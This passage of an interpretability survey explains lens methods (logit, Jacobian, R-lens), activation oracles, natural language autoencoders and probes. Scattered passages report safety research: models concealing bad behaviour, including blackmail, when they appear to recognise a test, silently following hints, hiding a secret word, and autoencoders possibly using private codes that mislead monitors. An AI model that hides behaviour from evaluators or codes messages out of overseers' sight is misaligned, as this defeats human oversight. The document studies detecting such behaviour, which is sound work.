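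Even a clear reading is ambiguous, because the lens uses the same row of W_U for "Texas" whatever the reason for its high rank. If the Dallas prompt had mentioned Texas, the high rank could be an echo of the input. Otherwise, "Texas" could be an intermediate idea that the model uses to find "Austin". It could also be a rival prediction, if the model gives some probability to "Texas" as the next word.

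As a quick check, the researcher can look for the token in the prompt and in the final predictions, or take the reading at a position where the next token has nothing to do with the concept, such as just before a full stop. If the token tracks the state, replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt should change it from "Texas" to "California". Testing whether the model uses the state to reach the capital still requires an intervention.

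### Predicting where steering will work

Researchers who steer a model usually choose the layer by trial and error, often starting in the middle. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether the plain logit lens can predict which layer to use. It measures the share of prompts for which the lens's top token at a given layer is the correct answer.

Billa built 25 families of prompts, each with two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and about 88 prompts per answer. For each layer, the steering direction was the average activation for the target answer minus the average for the other answer. Billa added this direction to prompts with the other answer and measured how much the target answer's probability rose. The table gives the rank correlation between a family's best lens accuracy and its largest steering effect, with the number of families in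 brackets.

| Model | All usable families | Families with lens accuracy above 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

The last column is the harder test, because many families score near zero on both measures, which inflates the overall correlation. The result also depended on the families being uniform. Across families with different numbers of answers and prompt formats, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

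Billa tested ways of choosing a layer on five other families in Gemma-2-2B. The plain lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of them. For the fifth, geography, it chose the final layer, where steering did almost nothing. The tuned lens found the best layer only for geography. Trained linear probes were over 93% accurate at every layer, so their accuracy was little help in choosing one. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer overall.

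This is mostly because the unembedding W_U is linear. Apart from normalisation, W_U(h + d) = W_U h + W_U d, so adding a direction d late in the network promotes the tokens that d projects onto. An even quicker check is therefore to put the steering direction through the lens. For odd and even numbers, lens accuracy reached 27% but steering barely worked, and the token "odd" ranked below 13,000th when the direction was projected onto the vocabulary.

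Billa suggests skipping this kind of steering, which raises the probability of one particular next word, if lens accuracy never reaches 5%, and expects it to be viable above 10%. Low lens accuracy is not a reason to rule out steering a broader behaviour, such as refusing a request. In a separate demonstration on refusal, Billa chose the layer by how well the direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and steering worked from the middle layers onward.

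## The Jacobian lens: decoding what a model is disposed to say later

The tuned lens corrects for the different coordinates of earlier layers, but it tends to show the model's final answer too early. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which mostly avoids this problem. They measure how a slight change to an activation affects the model's outputs, average that effect over many texts, and use the average to translate activations into the last layer's coordinates. The top tokens in the resulting list are those the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later in the text.

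### Fitting the lens

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final residual stream changes when coordinate j of the residual stream after layer k changes slightly. If the change happens at position t, it can affect the final layer at t and at every later position t′. The lens matrix for layer k is the average over all such pairs of positions and over many prompts:

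Jₖ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t), with t′ ≥ t

The reading is then

softmax(W_U norm(Jₖhₖ))

If Jₖ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The derivatives come from backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train neural networks. It starts from a number that the model has computed and works backwards to find how each earlier number affected it. Fitting a lens takes five steps:

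1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the activations.
2. Pick one coordinate of the final residual stream and backpropagate from it at every position at once. For each position in each earlier layer, this gives the total effect on that coordinate, there and later in the text.
3. Average over positions to get one row of the matrix. The same backward pass goes through every layer, so it supplies this row for all of them.
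4. Repeat for every coordinate, which means 4,096 times in Llama-3.1-8B.
5. Average the matrices over prompts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000.

The second step sums effects that the formula averages. When all the texts have the same length, this changes only the overall scale, which the normalisation removes. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, backpropagation started from the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

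In the toy example from the logit lens, suppose an early layer stores the two numbers in the opposite order, so (0.5, 2) means "Texas". The logit lens decodes this state as "Austin", with 81% probability. But nudging the first number at this layer changes the second number at the end, and vice versa, so J has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying by J turns (0.5, 2) into (2, 0.5), which the Jacobian lens decodes as "Texas", with 81% probability.

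Later layers add (−1.5, 1.5), which changes "Texas" to "Austin". If a small nudge doesn't alter this update, the update's derivative is zero, so it doesn't contribute to J. The tuned lens would be fitted to include the update, which is roughly why the J-lens is better at showing intermediate steps.

The lens averages the Jacobian over many prompts because the Jacobian from a single prompt would be a poor lens. If a prompt asks for the opposite of "hot", strengthening the model's representation of "hot" makes it more likely to say "cold", so a lens fitted to that prompt alone might translate "hot" as "cold". In most other texts, strengthening "hot" makes the model more likely to say "hot", and the average mostly reflects this general tendency.

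Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, explains why it helps to count later tokens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before it reaches the words that show which fact is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word at that point but quite likely to appear a few words later. Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the Anthropic paper's tests.

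### Reading, steering and swapping

Each row of W_U Jₖ is a direction in the residual stream at layer k, called the J-lens vector for that row's token. The lens ranks tokens roughly by the dot product of their vectors with the activation. A researcher interested in a single concept can compute the dot product for its vector alone, add that vector to the activation to steer the model towards the concept, or remove the activation's component along the vector.

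A swap exchanges two concepts. Let v be the vector for the concept the model has and w the vector for its replacement. The researcher writes the activation as a part along v, a part along w, and a remainder r at right angles to both, then exchanges the two coefficients:

h = a v + b w + r  →  b v + a w + r

The researcher has to solve for a and b together because vectors for related concepts overlap, so a plain dot product with "soccer" would include some "rugby". In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the swap leaves 4,094 unchanged.

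There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and they can usually add up to any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive coefficients. They found that the part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

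### Does the model use these directions?

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether the lens shows what a model is about to report. They told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. They tested swaps across fourteen categories, using replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers before the swap. The replacement reached the top five in 88% of trials.

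This is partly true by construction, since J-lens vectors are directions that affect what a model says. The researchers therefore repeated the test with concept vectors they found without the lens. To get each vector, they recorded the activation before the model responded to "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part had only 6–7% of the variance, but when both parts were rescaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the replacement in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

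Even this split favours the part of each vector that lines up with output words. A better test uses a concept that the model needs but never says. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider, and "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, swapping in a random concept of the same kind produced the answer matching the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

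Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. That is evidence against these swaps working because the "spider" vector already contains some "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. The researchers also built vectors for the intermediate concepts from average activations and split each into a J-space part and a remainder, as before. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect had gone through the J-space.

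A concept can appear in the lens without affecting the behaviour being studied, because not everything a model does depends on the J-space. For a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the famous author the model named for the passage's language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" appeared in the lens during that task too.

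The lens can also miss information the model is using. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires some record of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length, or for something that depended on it, such as the first letter of the number. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, as with the logit lens, particularly for something the model does routinely.

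### Comparison with the other lenses

The paper's appendices compare the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses on six kinds of prompt. Each has a known intermediate concept that is in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, such as the correct spelling of a mistyped word or the planned rhyme for the next line of a poem. Gurnee and colleagues measured how highly each lens ranked this concept. The J-lens did best on all six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall.

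They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swaps also worked more often with J-lens vectors on all three Claude models.

The J-lens's advantage depends on the layer. None of the lenses gave meaningful readings before about 38% of the model's depth. From there to about 58%, the J-lens began to recover intermediate concepts, while the logit lens mostly didn't. The logit lens then caught up, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the next token, so there is little reason to fit a lens for late layers.

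The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a good thing, since the lens is supposed to show what the model is disposed to say later.

The researchers also list several limits. Like the logit lens, the J-lens can only show single tokens. It gives them as an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any sign of how the model relates them. Some readings make no sense even in the middle layers. In the first third of the model the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers could not tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there.

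### Two replications

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a J-lens to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They used only 25 prompts because the original comparisons had shown that ten were almost as good as a thousand. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed:

| Test | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
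| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared across languages | Replicated |
| Mistyped words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, though related words ranked high |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The results on two-step questions are the most disappointing, because the intermediate step should have a larger effect than the answer in layers before the model has computed the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. The other failures could come from mistakes or from the model being weaker than Claude. Nanda still finds the original evidence convincing, especially the arithmetic example. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers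 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking in that order.

Another attempt, on the much smaller GPT-2, mainly compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and fitting it to more text did not help. This is consistent with the original paper by Gurnee and colleagues, in which the J-lens also does worse on this measure.

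The J-lens also did worse on a second measure, the scores of the tokens one to five positions ahead, which is closer to the lens's purpose. This is some evidence against the idea that the lens reads upcoming words in small models. But a model can use a concept without writing the word for it. For example, "spider" never appears in the answer about legs. A direct test would use prompts with known intermediate concepts, but GPT-2 may be too weak to handle them. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

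The GPT-2 experiment shows that scoring lenses by rank can mislead. After its author set all but the largest 1% of the matrix entries to zero, the J-lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But its top five tokens were generic filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across 60 prompts. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well by ranking them highly regardless of what the activation contains.

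### Finding ideas and confirming them

Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses, and less so for confirming them. The best example is a transcript in which Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results and the lens showed that it had recognised a prompt injection (text planted to give a model instructions). Nanda says reading the transcript would not have brought this explanation to mind. Researchers might not even need to go through the readings by hand, since a language model could read the top ten tokens from every position and layer and flag anything odd. The comparisons on model organisms examine whether such readings help an auditing agent find a planted secret.

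Confirmation is harder because J-lens vectors push a model towards saying particular words. In some safety tests, removing vectors such as "fake" and "fictional" brought out bad behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. The model may have recognised the test without saying so. But removing the vectors might also have stopped it from writing that the situation looked fake, and what a model writes early in a response affects what it does later. Nanda thinks unspoken recognition probably also played a part, because the model didn't blackmail anyone in the original runs even when it hadn't mentioned a test.

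The lens's false positive rate is mostly unknown. One reader of Nanda's review set criteria in advance, then tested a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour on new data. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set. On control inputs with nothing to find, the lens scored 0.591. The tester called this chance, but the uncertainty range was 0.532 to 0.659, so the score would be slightly above chance if chance is 0.5. This is one small test, but it suggests checking whether the transcript's own words reveal the same thing before concluding that the lens has found something new.

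Trying the lens takes little compute. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, has J-lens readings that a researcher can browse without fitting anything. Fitting a lens takes one backward pass per coordinate for each prompt. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, four prompts took Nanda's group about an hour on eight H200 processors.

### Meta-tokens

Nanda's group also found, beyond what the original paper reported, that a lens on Qwen can show concepts that would need several tokens in English, because Qwen's vocabulary has many single Chinese tokens that stand for a whole phrase. After an ambiguous line such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, the lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence", then shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became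 much less prominent and the genre appeared earlier.

Nanda calls these interpretative meta-tokens because they seem to describe a kind of processing rather than the subject of the text. They also appeared on crossword clues, puns and gibberish, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. To test whether the tokens affect the model's responses, the group subtracted their vectors while the model read a pun about a boiled egg being "hard to beat". The model normally explained the joke, but in one example of a steered response it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Across 50 responses to each of six prompts, steering against these tokens reduced the model's recognition of puns, verse or requests for wordplay by more than the comparison steering did.

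The evidence is preliminary. The researchers chose the prompts by hand because the tokens were prominent in them. Steering at a single position had no effect, and removing the vectors completely had little effect. The tokens might only signal confusion, or the steering might have damaged the model in some other way. Still, the result is a reason to translate foreign words in a reading before dismissing them.

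### R-lens: clearer readings in early layers

The researchers who had replicated the J-lens on Qwen followed up in August 2026 with the R-lens. They suspected that early readings are noisy because errors build up as the derivatives pass back through dozens of layers. The R-lens leaves the forward pass alone and changes three rules in the backward pass, borrowing from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation:

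- Normalisation divides the vector by its size. The R-lens treats that size as fixed, even though a nudge to the vector would change it slightly.
- The MLP's nonlinear function multiplies each entry z by a factor that depends on z. The R-lens treats the factor as fixed.
- Many MLPs multiply two branches together. For a product ab, ordinary derivatives credit each branch with the full ab, or 2ab in total. The R-lens gives each branch half the credit.

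The R-lens found more of the known intermediate concepts than the J-lens on all but the smallest models tested, and the gap grew with model size. For a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly every model, removing R-lens directions also reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing J-lens directions did.

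This partly answers the question Gurnee and colleagues left open, since the early layers do contain readable concepts and the J-lens misses some of them. Most of these concepts reappear in later layers, where the J-lens detects them. The R-lens is therefore more useful for finding where in the model a concept first appears than for checking whether it appears at all.

### Concepts longer than one token

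In a test where a model considered blackmail, the J-lens showed only the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues tried two methods to get around this. One, the template lens, starts from a list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it without using it, and the researchers average the model's activations at the end of those passages. They then subtract the average for all the other words and correct for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. They can use the resulting vector like a J-lens vector.

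The template lens read "blackmail" in full. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the lens's vector for Tchaikovsky with its vector for Beethoven changed the answer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer without the steps before it, and it can only find words on its list. The second method, the oracle lens, trains two more models to propose phrases that together account for an activation. On faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug.

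Gong and colleagues offer an alternative called Concept Lens that takes less compute. It gives the model the original prompt and asks it to complete the fragments that a J-lens or R-lens finds, which produces a list of candidate concepts. It then puts each candidate into a fixed sentence telling the model to remember the concept, followed by "The capital of France is Paris." The activations on that unrelated sentence provide a vector for the candidate, and Concept Lens ranks the candidates by how well their vectors match the activation under study.

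They tested it on 2,400 prompts, each of which implied a concept several tokens long without stating it. The table shows how often the concept reached the top ten in at least one of the middle layers.

| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
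| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% |

The comparison disadvantages the template lens, whose word list included only 25.7% of the right answers. When the researchers supplied the right answer as a candidate, the template lens ranked it in the top ten for 68–81% of prompts, and Concept Lens did so for 80–99%. Most of Concept Lens's failures therefore come from not generating the right answer as a candidate. The R-lens's advantage also mostly disappeared in that test, so its main contribution seems to be better first fragments. Scores were lowest on Qwen3.6-27B, where swaps also worked least well and Nanda's replication gave inconsistent results.

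Because the prompt is in the model's context when it proposes candidates, the model could infer the concept from the text alone. To check for this, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and swapped in the activation from a matching prompt about a different concept. The ranking shifted towards the new concept, so the reading depends on the activation.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two logic puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. For the contradictory puzzle, the method's top concept was "contradiction between the statements", although the answer did not mention it. With a lens already available, preparing the method for Qwen3.6-27B took about six minutes on one A100 processor, compared with 20–30 hours plus $1,500–2,000 in fees for the template lens.

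A simpler option is to represent one concept by several related tokens. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, did this in models that process both images and text, and found that interventions generally had stronger effects as they added more tokens to the set. With image activations, the same uninformative tokens ranked near the top for every picture. To correct for this, they subtracted the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens.

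## Translating activations into sentences

Activation readers produce sentences rather than the lists of words that lenses produce. The three main designs differ mostly in training. Patchscopes needs no training, an activation oracle is trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural language autoencoder is trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

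### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model has retrieved by the last token of "United States". The researcher runs the model on that text and stores the token's activation at some layer, then writes a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The currency of x is". While a model processes the second prompt, the researcher replaces the residual stream at x with the stored activation. The model then continues the sentence as though x stood for whatever the activation encodes.

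The model that reads the activation is usually the one that produced it, in which case no training is needed. If it is a different model, researchers first fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues point out in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) that the logit lens is a special case of this method, in which the activation is inserted at the very end of the model and only the unembedding acts on it.

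Each reading requires generating one short piece of text, but the result depends on the wording of the second prompt and the layer where the activation is inserted. Li and colleagues followed earlier practice by inserting each activation at every layer in turn and counting a success if any of the outputs contained the right answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gives each activation 32 attempts. A researcher who doesn't already know the answer can't use this method to pick out the correct output.

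### Activation oracles

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about activations, a task they called LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on a much wider mixture of tasks, hoping they could then answer questions unlike any in their training data. The user supplies one or more activations and a question in plain English, and the model returns a short answer.

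The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, each activation v is added to the residual stream h at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length as h:

h → h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, and also differences between two activations.

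Training uses about a million examples with known answers. Roughly 400,000 are questions about a system prompt ("What is the assistant's tone?") or yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other 600,000 or so, the oracle receives up to 20 consecutive activations and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came just before or after them. Supervised fine-tuning makes the right answers more probable by changing only a small set of added weights, so training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

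The oracles did better than untrained readers on seven classification datasets absent from their training, and matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tests with hidden behaviours. Results on ordinary reasoning were much worse. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on Qwen3 models and judged 49.4% of the answers in one test too vague to be useful. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". When asked to predict the model's answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle repeatedly gave 10 or 12, even when the right answer was −8,369.

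The oracle was also asked whether a user's stated preference had influenced the model's answer. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was at most 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe scored 0.77, but on the same data it was trained on.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests understate what oracles can do. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy on one such task was 0.50 even though the relative scores of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. This bias can't explain the 0.60, which was already an AUC. The paper's other argument, that oracles do better with activations from more tokens, is more persuasive. Asked why a model was about to change its mind, the oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50 tokens. The second score was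 higher than Qwen3-8B's when it answered the same question from the full text.

Bauer and colleagues also replaced the LatentQA examples. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half. This and other changes raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still call the gain in capability marginal and say the new oracle is mainly more pleasant to use, because it is more specific and follows instructions better.

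### Natural language autoencoders

With an oracle, the researcher still has to think of a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method in which the user supplies only an activation and gets back four or five short passages about it.

The system has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation h in place of one token's starting vector in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z and produces a vector R(z). Training minimises the average of

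‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

So 0 means the description was no help and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads hundreds of thousands of snippets and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This brings the fraction to about 0.3–0.4. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that let the reconstructor get closest to h. The reconstructor keeps learning during this stage, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting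 from its earlier style. The finished systems reached a fraction of 0.6–0.8.

Nothing in the loss requires readable English. Some early runs without the first stage produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

This design takes the most compute of the three. The second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors for Gemma-3-27B. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to read every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. But they have released trained autoencoders for several open models, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on, with little loss in variance explained.

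The best argument for the method comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. It is hard to think of a question they could have asked an oracle that would have led them to these examples.

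They also tested whether a description matched something the model used. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

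### Does the answer come from the activation?

Suppose a researcher inserts the activation for "United States" into a reader, asks about the currency, and gets "dollar". The model under study may have retrieved "dollar", or the reader may have recovered "United States" from the activation and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge. In the second case, the researcher has learned only what was in the prompt. Li and colleagues call information privileged if a researcher can get it from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs, and they tested whether readers provide any privileged information.

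First, they gave an ordinary copy of the reader the text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of factual question.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Next they trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations and asked an ordinary Llama the same questions about the recovered text. Llama did about as well as the trained reader on most of the six. Neither result proves that the readers worked by recovering the input text and answering from it, but good scores on these questions can't rule that out.

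For the third test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model under study on biographies of fictional people, which gave it facts the readers lacked. The trained reader named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted what a person's name suggested, but only 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the facts among people. With invented names and invented facts, both kinds of reader scored zero on every question.

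A score of zero could also mean that the activations didn't contain the facts. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test and found that their fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people but were near chance on reworded yes/no questions. The models' own knowledge was therefore fragile. The oracles, reading activations from little more than a name, got about 14% right on the open models, where untrained readers got about 5%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles got 35%. They had never seen these facts and couldn't have guessed them from the names, so some of the information must have come from the activations, though the oracles still failed to recover most of it.

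Jakkli and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of the text from that of the model's state. They gave a model either a complete problem or one with a key fact missing, then forced it to write the same neutral words in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". They gave the oracle the activations on those words and asked it whether information was missing. Its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. On questions about topics censored in China, the oracle did as well or better without activations. But when they steered a model very weakly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected it before another language model could detect any change in the text.

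*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives perhaps the most encouraging evidence. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of the 32 phrasings tested, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the document itself. Its activations apparently contain information about these traits that it can't report when asked. That is useful to an auditor, but it isn't privileged information in the strictest sense, because Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone.

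### What a reconstruction score can establish

A description that the reader made up entirely wouldn't help anyone rebuild the activation, so autoencoders seem to address Li and colleagues' objection. Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a passport number identifies a person.

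*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that good reconstruction does not guarantee that descriptions are accurate as a human would read them. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "cat" and "dog" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead a human reader whenever they mentioned either animal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested for such private codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and the variance explained fell only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two released autoencoders.

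False claims are the larger problem in practice. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an autoencoder started from deliberately implausible descriptions. The autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, but its descriptions contained about a tenth as many plausible claims.

Denamganaï therefore tested the descriptions directly. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model had to pick out a true account from rivals with one or two details changed. To allow for lucky guesses and giveaways in the wording, Denamganaï also measured the score with shuffled evidence, which no longer belongs to the conversation in question, and computed

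gain = (score − shuffled score) / (perfect score − shuffled score)

Using the autoencoder's descriptions as evidence gave a gain of 12% on Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% using the transcript. An activation oracle's answers gave 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58–74% on Qwen across the different ways of reading them.

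Anyone with the transcript can read it directly, so Denamganaï also tested for something that can't be determined from the transcript, which is whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe detected this in the activations of both models, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. This is stronger evidence against the autoencoders than the first test, because here the information was in the activations and their descriptions left it out.

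More training doesn't always make the descriptions more informative. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods a model used on maths problems.

Researchers can also disagree about what an accurate description means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rate tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking about tests and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of "this prompt looks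 artificial" would respond in the same way, so the results don't show that the model believed it was being tested.

### Reading the descriptions

Translating an activation into sentences can give a stuck researcher an open-ended guess about it when nobody has named a concept to look for, but the descriptions can include invented details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their themes. They found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They observed both patterns in claims about the input text, which they could check, and the patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

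A researcher can ask an oracle the same question several times. When Bauer and colleagues asked for a secret word that a model was hiding, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The answer was right in 94.3% of the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

Answers can agree because the reader gives the same answer whatever the activation, like the oracle that kept answering 10. To test for this, the researcher can ask the same question with no activation, and again with one from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same in both cases, it probably came from the reader or the question. As with the J-lens, the researcher should also check whether the transcript alone suggests the same idea.

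## Probes: training a classifier on activations

Researchers can get ideas from an activation reader that nobody had in mind. A researcher who already has an idea can often test it more directly with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. The researcher has to name the property the probe should detect and supply labeled examples.

### The recipe

1. Collect texts with and without the property, and label them 1 and 0.
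2. Run the model on each text and save the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position.
3. Hold back some of the texts and fit a classifier to the activations from the rest.
4. Score the classifier on the texts held back.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. For an activation h, it computes the probability that the label is 1 as

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

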